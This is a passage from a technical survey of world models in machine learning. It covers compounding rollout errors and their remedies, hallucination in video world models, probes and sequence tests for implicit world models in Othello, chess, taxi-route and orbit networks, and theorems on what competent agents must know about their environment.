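This bound is the tightest possible under these assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step on which the cup is upright, and gentle pushes never tip it. The model gives each push a 1% chance of tipping the cup, and a tipped cup stays tipped. The model therefore predicts only a 37% chance that the cup is still upright after 100 pushes. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's estimate is 50.3. Lobel and Parr also show that planning with the model can produce a policy that falls short of the truly best one by up to twice the value error.

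### When errors stay small

Real errors are often far below these bounds. The lemma assumes that misplaced probability goes from the best possible state to the worst, but most models make smaller errors, such as predicting that the cup will be slightly to one side of where it ends up.

Many environments also shrink differences between states. If two cups slide across felt at slightly different speeds, both soon stop, and the difference in speed disappears. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures one-step error as a distance between states and obtains a bound with the factor 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γη)), where η is below 1 if the dynamics shrink such differences. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 198 at η = 0.5 and 10,000 at η = 1.

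Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested this on simulated linear systems in which one number, ρ, sets whether a disturbance dies away or grows. When ρ was well below 1, the rollout error soon levelled off instead of compounding. As ρ approached 1, accuracy deteriorated quickly, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot. The system's dynamics affected the errors more than the design of the network did. (Chaotic systems, which amplify small errors however good the model is, have a section of their own.)

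Errors can also cancel. Suppose L = 1 and each step adds an error of about 1 mm. If the errors point in random directions, the total after 100 steps is typically about 1 cm, but if they all point the same way, it is about 10 cm. Training tends to remove consistent bias on the training data, but once a rollout leaves that data, every step can be wrong in the same direction. A planner adds to the risk because it tends to choose plans that the model's errors make look better than they are, as the section on accuracy outside the training data explains.

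### Drift in video models

The drift is easy to see in video models. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gave eight models the same starting images and the same nine rounds of instructions, and scored each round on whether the content and style stayed consistent. Consistency fell in every model as the rounds went on. Wan 2.1 dropped from about 90% to 30%, and MiniMax, Cosmos 1 and Gen-3 were below 60% after round seven. The most stable model was PAN, which the same team built.

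All the models on the list predate Genie 4, so the scores are a poor guide to the newest systems. The scores also measure only consistency, not whether the video matches what actually happened next.

Video models can also make errors about objects that leave the picture. When the camera turns away from a cup, the model has to keep the cup's position in memory, but many video models can use only a limited number of past frames. If the frames showing the cup are no longer available when the camera turns back, the model generates a plausible tabletop, perhaps with no cup or with a different one. A score that compares neighbouring frames won't detect this error, because each frame follows smoothly from the last. A better test turns the camera away and back, then compares the views before and after.

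### Three kinds of hallucination

Some bad rollouts have causes other than compounding errors. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) use "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but no longer matches the environment, and they trace it to three stages of the model.

- *Perceptual hallucination* happens in the encoder and decoder, before the model has predicted anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, the model may redraw the agent and the goal correctly but surround them with the walls of a maze from its training data. The test is to reconstruct real frames.
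- *Action-marginalised hallucination* means that the prediction hardly depends on the action. To detect it, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions between examples and divide the resulting error by the error with the right actions. They count a ratio below 1.1 as ignoring actions.
- *Scene-diverging hallucination* appears over several steps, as when a Pong ball jumps back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as divergent if it is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

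They measure image accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. An extra 10 dB means a tenth of the squared error.

The MMBench2 dataset contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, with the true actions, the rewards and a working simulator for every task. The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter model, based on the Dreamer 4 design, on 200 of the tasks, then tested it on ten of those and on the ten held-back tasks. The last two rows of the table show results on the held-back tasks after further training on 50 recordings of a random policy per task.

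| Tasks | Further training | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout, compared with repeating the last frame (dB) | Action-shuffle ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | none | 38.2 | +4.2 | 1.84 |
| Unseen | none | 17.2 | −12.5 | 1.29 |
| Unseen | dynamics only | 17.2 | −11.3 | 1.73 |
| Unseen | encoder, decoder and dynamics | 35.8 | +2.7 | 2.00 |

On unseen tasks, the model's images were already wrong at step zero, before it had predicted anything, as its reconstructions show. Its rollouts alone would suggest that the errors came from severe compounding. Retraining the dynamics made the predictions respond to actions again but barely improved the images, which recovered only when the encoder and decoder were retrained too. Another option is to borrow an encoder trained on far more video. The one from Wan 2.1 reconstructed the unseen tasks at 36.6 dB without any retraining.

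More accurate rollouts did not always improve planning. On a scale where a random policy scores 0.118, planning with the original model scored 0.276 on the unseen tasks. The score fell to 0.228 after full retraining on the random recordings and to 0.163 after retraining on recordings in which the agent did nothing, although the rollouts became much more accurate in both cases. Retraining on recordings of people playing raised it to 0.362. These averages come from three episodes per task, and the planner starts its search from a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, so the world model may not be responsible for the whole difference.

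Hansen and Wang also looked for warning signs that can be measured without knowing the true future. One is how far a predicted latent state moves when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. This signal and two others, each adjusted for how much the scene usually moves, had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.8 with rollout error on 9,000 held-out sequences. They scored between 0.92 and 0.94 at detecting divergent scenes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the amount of motion in the scene alone scored 0.93. The signals had a clearer advantage over motion in detecting ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80.

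The same signals can guide data collection. Hansen and Wang had the agent carry out the actions with the largest re-encoding error. Fifty of these recordings per task raised the planning score to 0.325, close to the result with human play.

The paper concludes that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage. Its experiments show that coverage matters at all three stages, but they kept the model's size and design fixed, so the results can't show that coverage matters more than either.

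### Training on the model's own outputs

The most direct remedy is multi-step training, which runs the model forward for several steps on its own predictions, as in use, and compares each prediction with the recording. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a window of real latent states. At each step they drop the oldest state and append the newest prediction, until the window contains only predictions. The loss covers every position in the window, and its gradients pass back through every step, so training penalises an early error for the later errors it causes.

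One study compared three versions of one model on LIBERO Long, a set of simulated robot tasks. Each version predicted 100 environment steps from the same starting images and recorded actions. The study then used each version to improve a robot policy that had a success rate of 52.0%.

| Training | PSNR at step 100 (dB) | Average PSNR (dB) | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, real inputs | 15.5 | 18.5 | 61.4% |
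| Own outputs, loss on the last position only | 23.8 | 25.7 | 68.0% |
| Own outputs, loss on every position | 25.2 | 27.9 | 71.2% |

Training the model on its own outputs cut its squared image error at step 100 by a factor of about nine. The gain in policy success, about ten percentage points, is large enough to take seriously, but with 50 episodes per task, the gap between success rates of 68.0% and 71.2% could be chance. Even the model trained one step at a time helped the policy. Its images were very inaccurate by step 100, but the rollouts used to train the policy were only half that long.

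This remedy suits environments that are nearly deterministic. If the cup could either stay on the table or fall, it might stay in the recording but fall in the model's rollout. The recorded next frame would then be the wrong target, because the model's input shows a fallen cup.

### Short rollouts and when to stop them

Another approach is to keep rollouts too short for errors to build up. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO, which picks a real state from anywhere in the recorded data, rolls the model forward a few steps from there, and trains the policy on the result. Because the starting states come from late in the task as well as early, the policy still practises every stage.

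A short rollout may end before any reward arrives. To address this, Tang and colleagues, who also branch from real states, start most rollouts near the end of the task and gradually move the starting points earlier. Lambert and colleagues object more broadly that short horizons lose much of the benefit of a model that can look ahead.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found a case where short rollouts do harm. They study policies learned from a fixed log, with no further trials. To estimate the value of an action, the program adds up H predicted rewards, plus γ^H times a learned estimate of all later rewards. With γ = 0.99, that estimate's weight is 0.95 when H = 5 and 0.007 when H = 500. Learned value estimates tend to be too optimistic about actions missing from the log, so short rollouts make the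 program rely heavily on its least trustworthy part.

Ni and colleagues therefore train 100 models and stop each rollout when the models' predictions disagree more than they do anywhere in the logged data, rather than after a fixed number of steps. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Stopping earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement, cut the average score on 12 simulated locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5. They also rescale the network's hidden features at every step, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. Without this rescaling, predicted states in one running task diverged after about ten steps.

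Long rollouts do worse than other approaches on some tasks. Most competing methods instead control the optimism by penalising unfamiliar actions, and the best of them averaged 83.6 on the same datasets. On a set of maze tasks, Ni and colleagues' method scored 28.8, while the best competing model-based method scored 64.9.

### Memory and longer steps

A model that forgets a cup whenever the camera turns away needs memory, and shorter rollouts don't help it. The memory can be a longer window of past frames, a recurrent state like the one in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing model, or an explicit store of earlier views that the model can look up by camera position. There is little evidence on how much each contributes to stable video. *World Reasoning Arena* credits PAN's stability partly to its long context and partly to self-forcing (training on the model's own outputs), but reports no experiment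 that separates their effects. Memory also preserves mistakes, so if the model draws the cup in the wrong place, a perfect memory will keep it there.

A model can avoid feeding its predictions back into itself by generating many future steps at once. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such system, Diffusion World Model, tested at horizons of up to 31 steps. Policies trained with ordinary one-step models got clearly worse as the horizon grew from one step to five. However, when a model predicts all the steps at once, a policy can't react halfway through.

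A model that predicts in larger steps needs fewer predictions to cover the same period. Tang and colleagues' model predicts the result of five actions at a time, so it needs only 20 predictions to cover 100 environment steps. But larger steps make fast motions harder to predict, as happened with the robot's legs in the upper levels of H-JEPA.

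## Testing for world models inside sequence predictors

A network that predicts the next token has no component labelled as its model of the environment, so researchers must infer any implicit world model from the network's activations, its outputs or the way it learns a new task. Most use board games, street maps and simulated orbits, where they can check the network against known states and rules.

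### Reading the board from a network's activations

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer GPT network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The network, Othello-GPT, was given only lists of moves, not the board or the rules.

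After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues also chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without any game that began with it, and the network still erred only 0.02% of the time on games absent from its training data.

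The researchers used *probes* to test whether the network keeps track of the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. Here it took the activations after a given move and classified each tile as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of tiles at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on an untrained network, so the probe was not simply computing the board from the moves by itself.

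The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work when they instead classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The player about to move is black on one move and white on the next, and a weighted sum of the model's activations cannot make that switch. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

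A successful probe shows that the activations contain the board, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues tested this with an *intervention*:

1. Pick one tile, such as a white disc on E6, and let B′ be the same board with a black disc there.
2. Nudge the activations x until the probe reports B′, by repeating x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's error relative to B′ and α is a small step size.
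3. Run the next layer and nudge again, up to the last layer, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves.
4. Compare the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on B′.

The predictions shifted towards moves that are legal on the altered board. This is evidence that the board representation helps determine the output.

The evidence from chess is mixed. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used probes to edit a chess network's internal board, and the network's moves changed to match. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found little sign of a causal link between the internal board and the moves in most of the networks they tested. They trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each and read the board from the last layer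 with linear probes. If the networks chose their moves from that board, misleading the probe should produce illegal moves. But an opponent that played to maximise the probe's error was poor at forcing illegal moves, sometimes worse than one that played the moves the network rated most likely. When it did force an illegal move from a network trained on one of the largest datasets, that move was legal on the probe's board less than a fifth of the time. In the other cases, the network made a move that was illegal even on the probe's board.

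These probes read only the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its move. A board representation in the middle layers could still affect that move, which might explain the difference from Karvonen's result. Balogh and Jelasity's experiment still shows that an accurate probe is weak evidence without an intervention.

### A definition, and its guards against trivial cases

Researchers had been using "world model" loosely in these debates, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition based on probing. In the case of Othello:

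- W is the world, here the actual game, and α is the process that turns it into the network's input, here writing down the moves.
- f₁ is the first part of the network, which turns that input into activations. f₂ is the rest, which turns activations into a predicted move.
- M is a simplified image of the world, here the contents of the 64 tiles. The function φ reads M directly from the world, and g reads it from the activations.

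The activations contain the world model M if

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

Looking at the board must therefore give the same answer as writing down the moves, running half the network and applying the probe, though in practice approximate agreement is enough. Both φ and g must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear maps, because otherwise any function of the activations could be called a world model.

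Even with this restriction, some trivial cases would pass. The paper adds conditions to exclude them:

- *Learned.* No equally simple function computes M from the input. Whether an Othello tile is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, so finding that fact inside the network would show nothing. The colour of the disc is different, because it depends on every later capture. The condition is stricter than it looks. Word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear map of countries and capitals, so a language model whose activations contain a map may not have had to learn one.
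- *Emergent.* No equally simple function computes M from the output. A network trained to print the board would obviously contain one.
- *Causal.* M predicts how some aspect of the output varies. In a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, researchers found a neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing it at zero produced negative reviews, and fixing it at one produced positive ones.

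The definition covers only the current state, so a network could meet every condition and still lack the transition function that planning requires.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also deny that perfect accuracy is enough. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of all possible move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They add that the important question is often whether good performance will extend beyond the test data, and a table has nothing to offer for a sequence it doesn't list. The example has most force in tiny worlds. Othello has far too many games for a table, so high accuracy on unseen games there does rule out plain memorisation, though it leaves room for a collection of shortcuts that usually work. (Competence across many goals is stronger evidence than accuracy on one task, and a theorem in the next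 section recovers a model from the choices of an agent that has it.)

### Why legal moves are a weak test

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examine only which sequences a network accepts, not its activations. They assume that the environment is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and token. A network recovers the automaton if, after every valid sequence, it accepts exactly the continuations that the automaton allows.

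Getting every next token right would be enough for this, but getting almost all of them right is not, as a variant of Connect-4 shows. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is valid if its column still has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board. But if the board has 1,000 rows, columns are rarely full, so the model still picks a valid move in more than 99% of states.

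A better test has to check longer sequences of moves. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, implies that for any two different states, some continuation is valid from one and not from the other. Suppose two Connect-4 boards are identical except that column 3 has two free places on board A and three on board B. Every next move is valid on both or on neither, but the sequence 3, 3, 3 is valid only on B. The *Myhill–Nerode boundary* of two states is the set of sequences that are valid from both until the last move, which is valid from only one. Vafa and colleagues use two kinds of test to compare the true boundary with the one implied by the network.

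The *compression* test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The network scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. The *distinction* test uses two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the network accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that is correct. A network has to pass both tests, because the uniform guesser, which accepts every continuation after every sequence, gets a perfect compression score but zero distinction recall.

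### The taxi study

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned each taxi trip into a sequence with an origin, a destination and directions such as "east" and "north", then trained transformers with 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next direction. One training set used the shortest route for each trip, another used the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third used random walks.

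At first the networks seemed to perform very well, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The last column of the table gives the share of routes that stayed valid when each of the network's choices had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
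|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three networks score almost the same on legal turns and probes but very differently on detours. Even a 1% chance of a detour at each step cut the shortest-route network's valid routes from 99% to 69%. Distinction scores closely match the detour results. Compression scores are harder to interpret, because the random-walk network failed the compression test half the time and still handled most detours. It broke down only under extreme conditions, producing 74% valid routes when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

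The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could, but it had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and across other streets. For comparison, they randomly mislabelled turns in correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. This gave a map much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

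The random-walk network's training data was more varied, but also larger, at 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the shortest routes. Variety probably matters more, because training on 1.7 billion tokens of routes with altered street lengths brought almost no improvement. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the original Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on both tests and handled detours, while the one trained on championship games did neither.

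One weakness of the method is that the tester has to decide how much probability counts as accepting a token, because networks give every token some. The taxi study used a threshold of 1%. Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by searching for failures directly. Their attacker plays chess against the network and always makes the legal move after which an illegal reply is most likely. In ordinary tests, the networks trained on large datasets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, but the attacker still got every one of them to make an illegal move.

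In chess, random training games were not clearly better. The attacker succeeded 97% of the time against a network trained on 10 million random games, and just under 40% of the time against one trained on 16 million human games. This gap overstates how robust the network trained on human games is. When each game began with 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening, the attacker's success rate against that network rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that networks trained on human play steer games back towards familiar positions, where their errors don't show.

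Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, suggest that transformers compress history poorly because they can look back at every earlier token, so ordinary training does not require them to summarise those tokens. A recurrent network, by contrast, must fit the whole history into a state of fixed size. To encourage a transformer to compress, they train a second, small network to predict the transformer's next hidden vector from its current one and the next token, and use the prediction error to train the transformer as well. They prove that if this prediction and the next-token prediction are both exact, the hidden vector must contain everything in the history needed to predict the future. Real training is never exact, but they report more compact representations and better planning than with next-token training alone.

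### Testing how a network learns something new

How a network generalises from a few examples may also show what it has learned. Someone who knows Othello would assume that if two lists of moves lead to the same board, any question about the board has the same answer for both. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called the *inductive bias probe*, which, despite its name, does not read activations.

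For a world with finitely many states, the test assigns each state a random label, 0 or 1. It then fine-tunes the network on 100 labelled sequences, collects its predictions for other sequences, and repeats the process with new labels 100 times. Two measures summarise the results:

- R-IB, for respecting state, is how often the network gives the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state.
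- D-IB, for distinguishing state, is 1 minus how often it gives the same label to two sequences that lead to different states.

R-IB and D-IB are both rescaled so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. A network that always answers 0 scores 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB.

In a toy world where a walker moves along a line of five positions, every network predicted legal moves 100% of the time. But a transformer scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. These results fit Teoh and colleagues' account of transformers.

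The Othello results are harder to interpret. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures, lower than an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both to tell which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Across five types of network, the measures correlated strongly with success at one such task but only moderately with success at another. A low score therefore shows a departure from ideal generalisation, but it does not show that the network lacks useful knowledge of the board.

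Part of the departure arises because the networks learned roughly as much of the state as their training task rewarded, much as MuZero does. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Networks also tended to give the same label to different boards with the same legal moves. Treating such boards as the same is not safe for longer predictions, since their legal moves can differ two moves later.

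### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns something closer to Kepler's description or Newton's explanation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its forecasts were very good, with a squared error a hundred steps ahead of about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet didn't move.

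They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions alone do not determine the force. To allow for this, the researchers revealed the true force at two points on each test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's predictions. The true law is

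F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. Other samples gave different formulas, all of them nonsensical. The same procedure recovered the true law every time from a simple predictor that had access to the real masses, positions and velocities.

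### The reply from Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the failure came from design choices that are easy to change, and they make three changes.

The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. Before training, neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones, so the network had to learn the geometry of space from scratch. In the released network, the best linear map from the bins' vectors back to positions had an R² of only 0.86 (1 would be perfect). To see what helps, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on sine waves and found that

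1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Longer vectors hardly helped beyond eight dimensions. Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the problem, which the paper calls a lack of *smoothness*.

With ordinary numbers instead of bins, small errors again accumulate during rollouts until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. The remedy, called *stability*, is to add random noise to past positions during training so that the network learns to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks using ordinary numbers predicted better than networks using bins at every amount of data tested.

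The last change is *locality*. With 100 past positions available, the network's activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the results reversed: about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The reason is visible in a standard approximation of Newton's law,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t),

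where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network that sees only two positions has no long arc to extend, so to do better than a straight line it needs something equivalent to the acceleration.

This makes the Newtonian result less surprising than it sounds. The acceleration can almost be calculated by subtraction from the network's two inputs and its output, which is close to the trivial cases that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg want to exclude. Liu and colleagues also simplify the problem to a single sun of fixed strength, so their network never has to learn how force depends on mass. They too rely on linear probes, and a network could pass their test but fail the inductive bias probe.

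In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a force test closer to the original one. They kept the bins, the long history and next-token prediction, but gave the network coordinates relative to the star and also trained it to predict how its representation of each planet would change. After fine-tuning on 25 known forces per orbit, the average agreement between predicted and true force directions rose from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. This result comes from a single pretraining run. Training the network to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved its forecasts in all five runs and cut the average squared error from 0.86 to 0.14.

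The orbit studies suggest that scale alone was not the obstacle. Training on twenty billion tokens did not produce Newton's law in one design, but a much smaller experiment with a different design produced something like it. Low prediction error does not show that a network has learned the law either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a developer choosing by forecast error would have rejected the Newtonian network, because the networks with long histories forecast better. Their forecasts were better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

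The Keplerian network may also have a world model. For one planet and a fixed sun, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the planet's whole future path. The two networks' predictions would differ if something outside the data intervened, such as a passing star that deflected the planet. The Newtonian network would need only two positions from the new orbit to continue, whereas the Keplerian network would at first fit one ellipse to positions from both the old and new orbits. The experiments do not include this case, but the choice of world model should matter most for interventional predictions of this kind.

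### How far this carries over to large language models

Researchers have tried several of these tests on large language models, mostly on versions that are now old. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about seating three people, with clues such as "B is two seats away from C". GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 allowed the same further clues after both only 21% of the time. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters scored highest of the eight models on this compression test, at 53%.

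The 2025 study gave three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 times and ten force values, and asked them to predict the remaining force values. The prompt did not label the values as forces. Most predictions were poor, and none of the formulas fitted to the predictions was Newton's law. All three models had Newton's law in their training text, so the test measured whether they would recognise where it applied. It covered only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three.

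Accuracy at tracking a changing situation improves more clearly with model size. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 model did much worse once a puzzle contained two updates, while GPT-4o and a larger Llama 3 stayed acceptably accurate over more updates, particularly when they reasoned step by step. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), models with fewer than a billion parameters could track where people and objects were in a story, and large enough models were more accurate than people. Further training to follow instructions improved the models' explicit answers but not their implicit tracking, which suggests that they learned to track from next-token prediction.

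Step-by-step reasoning limits what we can conclude from the small experiments. A language model that writes down the state after each update can read it back later, so its world model is partly in the text. A probe of one activation vector, or a test that allows only an immediate answer, would miss that part.

Open-ended language also lacks the exact rules on which the Myhill–Nerode tests depend. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) argues that they do not suit tasks with no single correct answer, and checks whether a model's responses are consistent with one another instead. Consistency is easier to measure, but a model can be consistently wrong. *From Word to World* (2025) keeps a ground truth by fine-tuning language models to simulate text-based environments. An agent acts inside the simulation, and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment to see whether they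 still succeed. (WorldTest, covered later, also judges models through interaction.)

The small experiments therefore support a general warning better than any particular estimate. They show that a network can be almost perfect on typical sequences and still treat identical states differently, and that argument does not depend on the network's size. The failure rates, however, depend on the design, the training data and the task. A network trained only on taxi routes, for example, has never had a map to learn from. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a *local* world model, which operates for some inputs and not for others. If so, researchers would have to test each domain separately, because a language model's failure with seating plans would be little evidence about its knowledge of orbits.

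## What a competent agent must know about its environment

The previous section covered tests of particular networks. Another approach is to work out what any agent that can reach a wide range of goals must have learned about its environment, whatever its design or training.

### An old disagreement

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision or a central model. Several simple processes ran in parallel, each linking perception directly to action. Brooks's best-known claim is that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a cup again after every push has less need to predict where the cup will go.

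Two decades earlier, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, had argued that good regulation requires a model. In their setup, a system produces an event s, a regulator responds with r, and s and r together determine an outcome. The best regulators minimise the outcome's entropy, making it as predictable as possible. Suppose that a regulator sometimes answers the same s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to s must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it needs only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator is then a function from events to responses, r = h(s), which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

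This is a weak sense of "model", because h can be constant. Suppose a gentle push always leaves the cup upright, whatever the cup weighs. A robot that always pushes gently is then an optimal regulator, even though it has learned nothing about weight. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, though they consider those regulators unnecessarily complex.

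Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every regulator. An observer can treat each internal state of the agent as a "belief" that the environment is in one of the states compatible with continued success, and these beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and senses. But the theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so one unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues accept this and conclude that the model an observer attributes to an agent may be trivial. Success at one task therefore does not show that an agent knows much about its environment.

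### Competence at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, get a stronger result by requiring competence at many goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change over time, that the agent observes the full state, and that every state can be reached from every other. Two numbers describe the agent:

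- *Goal depth n.* A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a state or taking an action there, each due now, at the next step or eventually. Alternative sequences can be joined by "or". The depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
- *Failure rate δ.* For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

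For n above 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a), with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, except that its choices are deterministic.

### Reading probabilities off choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting P. Suppose a firm push tips an upright cup with probability 0.1, and the robot can always stand the cup up and refill it. A tester who doesn't know the probability could estimate it as follows.

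1. Offer the robot a choice of two tasks. It can press a left button and then give the upright cup 25 firm pushes, of which at most k tip it. Or it can press a right button and then give 25 firm pushes, of which more than k tip it.
2. Note which button it presses. The tester needs only this first action, so the robot never has to carry out the pushes.
3. Start with k = 0 and raise k until the robot switches from the right button to the left.
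4. Divide that value of k by 25 to estimate P.

This works because the tasks have no deadline and the robot can always return to an upright cup. Its actions between pushes don't matter, so the number of tips follows a binomial distribution that depends only on P. The right-hand task is better for k = 1, with a 73% chance of success, and the left-hand task is better for k = 2, with a 54% chance. An optimal robot therefore switches at k = 2, which gives an estimate of 0.08. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 could also wait until k = 3, which would give an estimate of 0.12, because at k = 2 the worse task's chance of success is still more than 80% of the better one's.

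More generally, the switching point k* must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) on each side, counting k* itself on both. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, then implies that k* is within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the expected number of tips in N pushes. Each push uses two subgoals and the button uses one, so depth n allows N = (n − 1)/2 pushes. Dividing the distance from the expected number by N gives the bound.

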